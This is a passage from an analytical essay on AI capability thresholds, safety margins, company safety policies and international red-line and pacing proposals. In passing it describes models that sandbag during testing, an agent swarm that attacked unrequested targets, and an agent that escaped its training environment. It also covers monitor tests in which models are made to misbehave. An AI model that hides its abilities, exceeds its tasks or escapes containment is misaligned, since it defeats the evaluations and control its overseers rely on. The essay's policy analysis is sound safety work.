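If the rate of progress doubles, capability rises twice as many points during each delay, so the company should act at about 129. If it kept its old action level of 135.5, its margin would be about 6 points too small.

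The last column shows that preparation can more than make up for the faster progress. At that speed, testing monthly cuts the margin by 5 points, and having the safeguards ready cuts it by another 5. Better measurement cuts it by less. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so a company would need a test four times as long to cut the margin by 1.65 points.

### The ability that testers miss

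The 5 points for missed ability are the hardest to justify. Anthropic (2023) concedes in the first version of its safety policy that nobody can truly put an upper bound on what a generative model can do. Ordinary technical problems can also hide ability. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the safety documentation for a model that browses the web and carries out tasks, describes biology tests by the outside group SecureBio. During two of them, the agent apparently began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of a long chain of searches. It then scored below the older model o3.

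Developers can shrink this part of the budget by testing several versions of a model and keeping the best result. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic tested versions from different points in training. It included some without safety training because a model that refuses to answer may look less able than it is. Its decision-makers saw the highest score any version reached. On one virology task, the versions with safety training did better than those without it, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), so testing only those without it would have understated the risk.

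A margin works for errors of roughly known size, but not for deliberate underperformance, because a model that recognises tests could hide 2 points or 40. Anthropic expected in 2023 that a more advanced model might conceal its abilities in some kinds of test. Widening the margin from 15 points to 20 would do little about this. The company would need separate evidence that the model was trying, which it could get, for example, by training the model briefly on similar tasks and checking whether its score jumped.

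### Whether to add the parts

Adding the parts assumes that everything goes wrong at once. Engineers often combine independent errors by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root, which gives a smaller total. Here the result would be

√(3.75² + 2.5² + 5² + 3.3²) ≈ 7.5

and the company would wait until 142.5. That is too late. A model that passed 142.5 just after a test would score 146.25 at the next one and 148.75 by the time the safeguards worked. If the testers had missed 5 points, its real ability would be 153.75, even with no sampling error.

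The formula fails because most of the budget isn't random error. Installing safeguards takes two months every time, and faster progress adds more points both during installation and during the wait for the next test. That wait varies and accounts for half of the 3.75 points on average, but a company that plans for the average will be late about half the time.

The formula is fine for the parts that really are random. Suppose testers typically miss 3 points and in bad cases 5. The typical 3 points belong in the sum, and only the other 2 can be combined with the sampling error:

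3.75 + 2.5 + 3 + √(2² + 3.3²) ≈ 13.1

This saves about 1.4 points, or a little over a month of progress, but the company would have to show that the two errors are unrelated. Simple addition is the better default with only two errors, though with 20 small errors it would make the margin much larger than necessary.

### Buffers in company policies

Anthropic's 2023 policy had an explicit budget of this kind. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. The company designed its tests to give warning before a model reached the next level, with a buffer of about sixfold in "effective compute". Effective compute is roughly the computation that a model of the same ability would have needed if training methods had not improved. Anthropic promised to test again after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning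 and better tools.

A model just below the alarm at one test could therefore grow fourfold in effective compute before the next. That left room in the sixfold buffer for a further 1.5-fold growth (6 ÷ 4) during the tests, which would take about two months if effective compute grew tenfold a year. The buffer had no allowance for installing safeguards, because Anthropic promised to pause training if they weren't ready. A pause can replace that part of the margin only if the company is willing to stop.

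Anthropic replaced this policy in October 2024, and a spokesperson later called the 2023 version "outdated", according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. By May 2025, some of its biology tests had two lines each. A score below the lower line ruled the danger out, a score above the upper line ruled it in, and a score between them meant more study was needed. These lines are more closely tied to the danger than a multiple of compute is. But the gap between two test scores doesn't widen automatically when progress speeds up, and its connection to the testing schedule is harder to see. Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026.

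Google DeepMind (2024) planned "early warning evaluations" to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The company aimed to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. The buffer between the alarm and the critical level was also to be at least sixfold, according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If the buffer were only sixfold, a model just below the alarm could reach the critical level by the next test, leaving no margin for error.

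The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), lets the company test more often or change its alert thresholds if faster progress makes the buffer too small. This is the adjustment from 135.5 to 129. The company may also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. An early warning should work this way, provided the company uses the time to prepare.

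### The safety margin in the EU's code

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define levels of risk in advance, mostly in terms of capability, and include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the margin to account for improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, and safeguards that people get around or switch off.

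Heron's budget leaves out the last of these because it assumes that the safeguards work from the day they are installed. If repairing them usually took an extra month after outsiders found the first holes, the company would need another 1.25 points. The reference to past accuracy is also useful, because a company could compare its earlier test results with what users later got out of the same models and replace the guess of 5 points with a measured figure.

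Signatories also have to estimate when their models will reach the next level, and to act if they can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. They must report their margins to the EU's AI Office before a model goes on sale. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that developers set the levels in advance, because this prevents them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. But the code sets no minimum margin and only requires it to be "appropriate". A margin of 3 points or 30 could satisfy that wording, and the AI Office could dispute only the company's justification for it.

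### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic's third safety level, ASL-3, applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was comfortably below that threshold, but it had improved on related tasks. After releasing it, Anthropic decided to protect its next top model to the ASL-3 standard whether or not tests showed the need. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons: the company wanted the safeguards in place before they were required, and it expected to spend time fixing the first version. In effect, the margin no longer had to include the time needed to install them.

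The next top model was Claude Opus 4. In one trial of it, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. This was a different trial from the one in which it raised scores 1.82 times. Anthropic had decided that the risk would stay acceptable if the model raised scores up to 2.8 times, and that a rise of 5 times would create significant extra risk.

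| Group | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Opus 4's result was 2.53, below 2.8, so on its best estimate Anthropic could have released the model with its old safeguards. It decided that 2.53 was too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger, and the margins of error support that decision. If they show the plausible range for each average, the multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) to 6.3 (76 ÷ 12). Combining the two errors statistically narrows the range to roughly 1.4 to 4.4, which still extends well past 2.8.

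Other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 scored 83% on one long virology task, above the 80% threshold meant to show that the danger was present, and 72% on another. Outside specialists found substantially more risk in some parts of the process. But the model beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the warning level of 27, and everyone in the planning trial made critical mistakes.

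Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, calling the step precautionary and saying it might switch them off if further tests cleared the model. Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that when the company can't tell whether it has ruled out the risk, it wants to "bias towards caution". Separate AI models read requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. The company offered rewards to people who found general ways around these filters. To make the model's weights harder to steal, it limited how fast data could leave its systems and required two people to approve some kinds of access. In July 2026 Anthropic was still applying ASL-3 protections, by then to Claude Opus 5.

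Anthropic was less strict with Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model it released at the same time under the old safeguards. By the same statistical method, Sonnet 4's multiple of 1.70 has a range of about 0.9 to 3.0, which also includes 2.8. Its scores on the two virology tasks, 55% and 63.5%, fell in the middle zone, where more study was needed. Anthropic had reasons for its decision, including Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 was about as capable as the previous model. Still, a company that acted whenever it couldn't rule out danger through testing would have applied the new safeguards to both models.

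Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, conclude that company tests are not strong evidence that AI can help amateurs make biological weapons. But they think Anthropic's decision was largely justified, because the tests don't rule this out. They also noticed that the upper line, a fivefold rise from the internet-only score of 25%, would require a score of 125%. If 100% was the highest possible score, no model could have reached that line, however dangerous it was, and only the lower line could affect the decision.

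### OpenAI's reasoning

In June 2025 OpenAI announced that it was adding safeguards ahead of models with greater ability in biology. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* (2025) reports that OpenAI thought it unacceptable to wait and see whether a biological attack happened. A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as having "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

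The test results were again mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, but it answered 4 of 10 very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Experts found that it could do days of research in minutes, but that it also made mistakes that could set a partly experienced attacker back by months.

OpenAI relied more on the trend than on any one result. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it argued that several small improvements could together push a model over it. Suppose the threshold is 150, a model scores 146, each release adds 1.5 points, and the test can't reliably detect a difference of less than 3. The third release would cross the threshold, at 150.5, even though no release looked different from the one before. A company that asked only whether the latest model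 was clearly more dangerous than the last would never act.

Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who thought releasing the agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI soon gave the same reasons in *GPT-5* for protecting one of its GPT-5 models. The analysis *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that OpenAI's case for a model's safety therefore depended, for the first time, on the safeguards working and not just on the model's lack of ability.

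Both companies acted because they couldn't show that a model was below the threshold, without waiting for proof that it was above. This makes the margin as wide as the uncertainty in the tests. If companies had to act only on proof, they would benefit from vague tests, but under this rule a vague result means extra safeguards, so they have a reason to pay for better tests.

### What a wide margin costs

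Both decisions may have been false alarms, since the later laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from that summer's AI models, but that would not prove they were bad decisions. Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million a year in computation and lost business, and protect against an attack that would do $100 billion of damage. The safeguards are worth having if they lower the yearly chance of such an attack by more than 1 in 2,000. Withholding the model altogether might cost $5 billion a year, and would have to lower the chance by more than 1 in 20 to be worthwhile. The same reasoning put the break-even chance of an analyst's error at 20% for a moderate loss and far lower for a catastrophic one.

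The right margin depends on what happens when a model reaches the action level. Heron's developer could switch on its filters at 135.5 and test monthly after that. Training can be stopped immediately, so the developer could wait until about 140.5 (150 − 1.25 − 5 − 3.3) to decide whether the filters were good enough to continue training. Google DeepMind moved in this direction in April 2026, when it added "tracked" capability levels that call for lighter measures below its critical ones.

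Filters also block harmless requests. Anthropic expected some of this and let vetted organisations, such as those doing legitimate biology, apply for exemptions. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, up from 0.13% for Claude Opus 4.1. Most of the refusals concerned chemical weapons, hacking and human trafficking, so the biology filters probably explain little of the rise. A company that withholds a model loses far more, because at 15 points a year, a margin of 14.5 points amounts to almost a year of progress.

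A company whose model reaches the action level will be tempted to decide that the level was too low, and sometimes it will be right. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for this, but if a test had triggered too early, the company had to confirm that the model was not close to the next level, write new tests and update the policy before it resumed training. Google DeepMind's rule for moving an alert threshold is less strict, since it relies on the company's own judgement that the model is still far from dangerous capability.

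Companies can also drop a promise before it becomes inconvenient to keep. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company's May 2025 policy contained no public definition. Anthropic still said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 protection. The model's system card describes the danger at that level as substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources, but calls this work preliminary. Outsiders could therefore see roughly what Anthropic had ruled out, but could not check it against a definition fixed in advance.

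A published budget would make such changes easier to judge. If Heron's developer wanted to raise its action level from 135.5 to 138, it could show that its safeguards were ready and that it no longer needed the 2.5 points set aside for installing them. If it couldn't name a part of the budget that had shrunk, the most likely reason for the change would be that it had a model scoring 137, which is above the old level but below the new one.

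## How rivals can agree on a limit

A company that keeps to its limit may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, and the danger may arrive anyway. So every company could prefer that they all stop at some level, yet keep going because it expects the others to keep going. Countries have the same problem with greenhouse gases, and economists have studied it by giving students money that they could lose as a group.

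### Ten players and a shared loss

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, ran a game with 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips and could buy up to ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Each chip bought paid everyone in the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15. Each player also had €20 that they couldn't spend, so nobody could lose money overall. The chips stand for cuts in emissions, and the €15 loss for a climate catastrophe.

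In the simplest version, the group needed exactly 150 chips. Each player went home with €32.50 if everybody bought 15, and with €20 if everybody bought only the cheap chips. In the other versions, the players knew a range in advance, and a computer picked the required number from it at random after everybody had paid. Before paying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but they could break the pledge.

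| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss (out of 10) | The other groups | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | Lost | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | At least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | Lost | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | Lost | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | One had a 7% chance, the rest lost | 18% |

The average requirement was 150 in every version, but widening the range from 10 chips to 20 was enough to destroy cooperation. With the widest range, most players bought nothing or only the ten cheap chips.

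### Why an uncertain threshold defeats cooperation

A player who leaves out one expensive chip saves €0.95, the €1 price minus the €0.05 the chip would have paid back. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and would otherwise have them, leaving one out costs that player €15, so nobody does it. If the requirement could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one chip fewer raises the chance of the loss by only 1 percentage point, which costs the player €0.15 on average, so each player does better by leaving the chip out. But when all ten do this with all their expensive chips, they each end up with €20 instead of the €30 they would have had by buying 200 chips together.

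The saving equals the expected loss when the range is 15.8 chips wide (15 ÷ 0.95). Cooperation broke down between ranges of 10 and 20 chips, as this calculation predicted. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett describes a known threshold as nature enforcing the agreement.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that cooperation survives uncertainty about the size of the loss but collapses when the location of the threshold is uncertain. If the loss in the game could be anything from €5 to €25, it would still average €15, far more than the €0.95 that a player saves. Researchers who want to help rivals agree should therefore work first on finding where the danger begins, even if they can say only roughly how bad it would be.

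The same is true of the earlier example, in which the danger point lies between 6 and 10. The developer should stop at 6 if it would lose 20 by crossing that point. But if the loss of 20 is spread over the whole world and the developer bears only 2 of it, the developer gains by going on to 10. It would stop at 6 only if the danger zone were less than 2 units wide. Human extinction is different, because the head of the company would lose as much as anybody else. The main obstacle there is that some developers don't believe in the danger.

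Barrett and Dannenberg apply their result to the planetary boundary for carbon dioxide. If the tipping point lies between 350 and 550 parts per million, countries might do best together by stopping at 350, yet go past 550 if they act separately. The comparison is rough because students who play once for about €30 can't punish each other later, as governments can. Related experiments give some reason for hope. Groups that face an uncertain threshold still contribute more than groups that face none, and they do better when members show early that they are willing to contribute a fair share. Groups do worst when they don't know even the probabilities, which is the position AI developers are in.

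### Whether an agreed limit can replace a natural one

People can choose an exact limit even if they don't know exactly where the danger begins. According to Climate Central, Barrett thinks scientists will never bring the uncertainty about climate thresholds close to zero. But if Heron's developer and its rivals agree to stop at 60 solved tasks, they all know what the limit is, even though the danger might begin anywhere between 60 and 85.

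An exact limit still needs enforcement, because a player who crosses it doesn't automatically lose anything. Suppose the ten players with the 100–200 range agree to buy 200 chips. Each can still save €0.95 by buying one fewer, at an expected cost of €0.15. A fine of a little over €0.80 for each missing chip would make cheating unprofitable. If inspectors noticed only half the missing chips, the fine would have to exceed €1.60. Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar conclusion about treaties and recommend penalties like those in the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricts trade with countries that stay outside it.

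Agreement is also harder in AI than in the game because AI companies can't make up for a reckless rival. In the game, if one player buys no chips, the other nine can still reach 150 by buying about 17 each. But if the danger begins at 70 tasks and one company releases a model that solves 80, it hardly matters whether the other nine stopped at 60 or at 40. An agreement therefore has to cover every developer that could reach the danger level and penalize those that break it.

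### Red lines

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing agreed on five red lines. The lines rule out any AI that can replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly agree and take part, and any that can carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses. Nor should a system substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, unduly increase its own power, or consistently mislead its designers and regulators about whether it could cross the other lines. The signatories included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao.

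The scientists wanted countries to keep registers of powerful models. They also proposed making access to global markets depend on an international audit of whether a country's rules met a common standard. Loss of market access is the kind of penalty Barrett and Dannenberg recommend, and most later proposals lack one. But the red lines contain no numbers, and words such as "serious", "substantially" and "unduly" leave a lot to argue about.

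The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026 shows how hard it would be to apply capability limits. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that the economic damage was minimal, but worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. The Beijing line concerns what a system is able to do, so minimal damage doesn't prove that the agents hadn't crossed it. To settle the question, somebody would have to estimate how much damage they could have done.

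In the Global Call for AI Red Lines, issued in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, asked governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. They suggested examples but left the choice of lines to governments.

By early December 2026, governments had agreed on no such limit. In September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Later that month, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that America would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. In late November, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was still urging countries to set up safeguards within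 a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

Talks on autonomous weapons have gone no better. Negotiators in Geneva could agree only to keep talking for two more years, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). These failures show that a deadline of about 15 months was unrealistic, particularly when nobody had yet chosen the red lines. Red lines may still be a good idea, since countries took more than a decade to negotiate the ban on chemical weapons.

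The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would put red lines into American law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

Banning precursors builds in a margin, because the ban would apply before anybody had built a superintelligence. But the margin may be very wide. Reason magazine objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Some supporters might welcome that, but banning products that people already use is much harder than banning products that don't exist yet. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress.

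### Limits relative to people

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits that would loosen over time. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they see reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure of progress.

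*People must remain in control of the future* doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, concludes that the proposal amounts to no limits at all.

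Downes is right that no company could break the rule as it stands, so a rival could agree to it today without changing its plans. Altman and Brockman have described the kind of monitoring condition they want, and the rule would become a real limit if companies turned that condition into a test. For example, auditors might secretly make a model misbehave in 100 tasks, and the company could go past the threshold only if its monitors caught the misbehavior in at least 95.

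Another problem with tying the limit to human ability is that AI tools can raise people's scores, and therefore the limit. Suppose AI may score up to 1.5 times as high as the best people on some index, and those people score 100 on their own, so the limit is 150. If they score 120 with AI tools, the limit rises to 180, although nobody has improved the safeguards. Each new model would then help to raise the limit for the next. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits can increase "as human capabilities grow", which doesn't settle whether AI tools count. Testing people without AI would keep the tools from raising the limit.

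Altman and Brockman want shared rules partly so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". So a company can stop by itself, at least for a while, but it has a reason to want its rivals to stop too.

### Waiting before a model helps to build the next

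Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a more specific proposal on the same day. In September he had asked for outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law based on that plan. Companies would have to assess the risks of each frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, submit it to tests, and give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

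The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build the next generation of models. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, the company can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time. Parekh adds that Amodei describes the wait and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

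A waiting period suits an agreement between rivals because they can all count days without having to know where the danger begins. An auditor can also check compliance. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that the developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and that the waiting period start when the auditor receives it. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named model early, for example to stop another model already doing damage.

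The rule's weak point is the phrase "significantly more capable". As with marginal risk, a company could avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps and comparing each version only with the one before. annawang would compare each version with the last model that completed a wait, so the small improvements would add up until they triggered the rule.

Waiting also delays a company by less than the length of the wait, because its researchers keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research 3 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 4 times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the company does work that would take 180 days without AI, instead of 240. With the new model, it can make up the missing 60 days of work in 15 days, so the wait delays it by only 15 days.

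These delays add up over several generations of models. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the same group, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimates agree closely, but they come from the same model of progress, so they don't confirm each other.

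In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Gould and Bostock's result for a 60-day wait, each day of waiting produces an average of about 2.1 days of delay. At that rate, even one extra year would require a wait of almost six months. The wait would probably have to be longer, since their 60-day wait produced less delay per day than their 14-day wait.

Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling a delay of this length "very substantial". Lifland calculates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's other research continues. Six weeks may still be useful for Amodei's stated purpose of improving security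 and alignment before training begins.

The table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | What it forbids | Number | Who checks | What lifts the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red lines | Five abilities and behaviours | None | National registers and an international audit | Nothing |
| Global Call | Whatever governments agree to forbid | Only a deadline, the end of 2026 | For governments to decide | For governments to decide |
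| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits | A list of traits instead | A new federal department | A change in the law |
| Altman and Brockman | Passing a threshold without adequate safeguards | None yet | Not stated | Evidence that the safeguards are adequate |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a new model to improve the next | 60 to 90 days | Evaluators and a government agency | Time, unless the agency extends it |
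| Anthropic's own wait | The same | 14 days | Evaluators that Anthropic lets in | Time |

Only the waiting periods have a number that rivals could adopt now. They limit how fast companies improve their models but not how capable the models eventually become, so a company could observe every wait and still build a model that the Beijing scientists would forbid. Amodei's law would need the separate capability thresholds to prevent that, and Amodei hasn't given numbers for those.

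### Who benefits from the rules

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei's concern is probably sincere but objects that Amodei wants the government to require the tests and audits that Anthropic already does. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on the company for access, and who could earn several times as much working for it, would be in a much weaker position.

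This criticism appeared in September, and Amodei's second essay partly answers it by proposing compulsory evaluators and tests and government power to block a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. A company that only wanted protection from regulators would be unlikely to ask for these. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the company's arrangements for its own evaluators, which include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These address the problem of evaluators who hope for a job, but not the company's power to end the arrangement.

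Rules with a fixed cost favour large companies. If evaluators, audits and secure facilities cost $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 25% for one with $200 million. Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small developers would pay nothing, but newcomers would still find it harder to challenge the leaders.

The waiting period, by contrast, slows the leader most and gives followers time to catch up, because it applies to models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. Anthropic would therefore be unlikely to choose this rule to protect its lead.

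Investors seem to have thought the voluntary steps would cost Anthropic little. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, and Parekh puts the rise at about 8% in early trading. This is weak evidence against the idea that shareholders will punish any company that slows down, since one morning's share price reflects many things.

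Amodei also thinks companies can influence each other without a formal agreement, and calls this a "race to the top". When people choose to work at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, those companies usually become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but points out that a company leading by example is also leading the race to build superintelligence. Companies are also most likely to copy practices that are cheap or help with hiring, and much less likely to copy a rival that withholds its best model.

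### Rivals in other countries

Amodei considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, it would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead, assuming Chinese companies didn't slow down at all. The United States would therefore still be ahead after the wait, but a delay of a year or two would use up the whole lead. Amodei wants stricter export controls on chips to keep China further behind.

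Lifland expects making superintelligence safe to take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead, and concludes that a deal with China is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how long safety research will take. If Amodei is right that a year or two would make a large difference, American rules and export controls might be nearly enough.

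Trump's speech to the UN makes a broad international agreement unlikely for now. A narrower one with China may be easier, and Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model for a coordinated slowdown. It said all the leading companies would have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he doubted this was a genuine call to slow down.

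The missile comparison also shows that an agreed limit can collapse. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, and each side's inspectors watched the other do it. Inspections helped the agreement last three decades, but neither side was willing to keep to it alone. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

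### Promises that depend on competitors

AI companies have written similar conditions into their policies. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had gone ahead without equivalent ones, and Anthropic has since dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. OpenAI's April 2025 policy has a comparable clause, but OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

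These clauses are hard to reconcile with what the companies say about shared limits. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman told a conference no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do.

A conditional promise can sometimes support an agreement. Suppose the players with the 100–200 range play many rounds, and each promises to buy 20 chips as long as everybody else does. A player who buys one chip fewer gains €0.80 on average in that round. But if the others then stop buying expensive chips, that player loses about €10 in every later round. The threat works because everybody can see who cheated and everybody wants the agreement to survive.

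Company clauses don't meet these conditions. Each company judges for itself whether a rival has gone ahead, often without knowing what safeguards the rival uses internally. The rival may never have promised anything, or may not care whether others follow. Then the clause doesn't deter the rival and only leads other companies to copy it.

Suppose five companies share a limit, and each has a 10% chance of breaking it in a given year for reasons of its own. If the others keep to the limit when one breaks it, an average of 0.5 companies will be over it. If the others all follow the first company that breaks it, there is a 41% chance that all five will be over, and the average rises to about 2. A false rumour that one company had broken the limit would have the same effect as a real breach.

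A company can reasonably argue for relaxing some safeguards after a rival breaches the limit. If the rival's free model already gives out certain dangerous information, filtering the same information from the company's model prevents less harm. But the breach doesn't justify weaker protection of the company's model weights, because anyone who stole them might gain abilities that the rival's model lacks. A clause could therefore list the safeguards that a company may relax and require an outside body to confirm the breach first.

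Amodei's longer waiting period also depends on competitors, since Anthropic has not promised to wait 60 to 90 days alone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Häggström calculates that 14-day waits for six generations of models would add only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait. If a 60-day wait sets a company back by about 15 days per model, as in the example above, Anthropic could try it for a model or two without losing a lead of several months, despite the usual objection that a less careful company would take the lead.

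Companies could also promise more restraint on the condition that their rivals match it. Anthropic could promise to wait 60 days once OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise to do the same. If they refused, Anthropic would not have to wait. The offer would also show whether competition is the real obstacle to the longer wait. Lawyers would have to check it first, because competition law can forbid rivals from coordinating in ways that hold back their products. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

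## How to tell whether a limit is holding

A limit fails if people cross it and carry on, or if they change it as they get close. Countries have mostly crossed environmental limits without changing them. AI companies write their own limits, so they can also change them.

### Seven boundaries crossed

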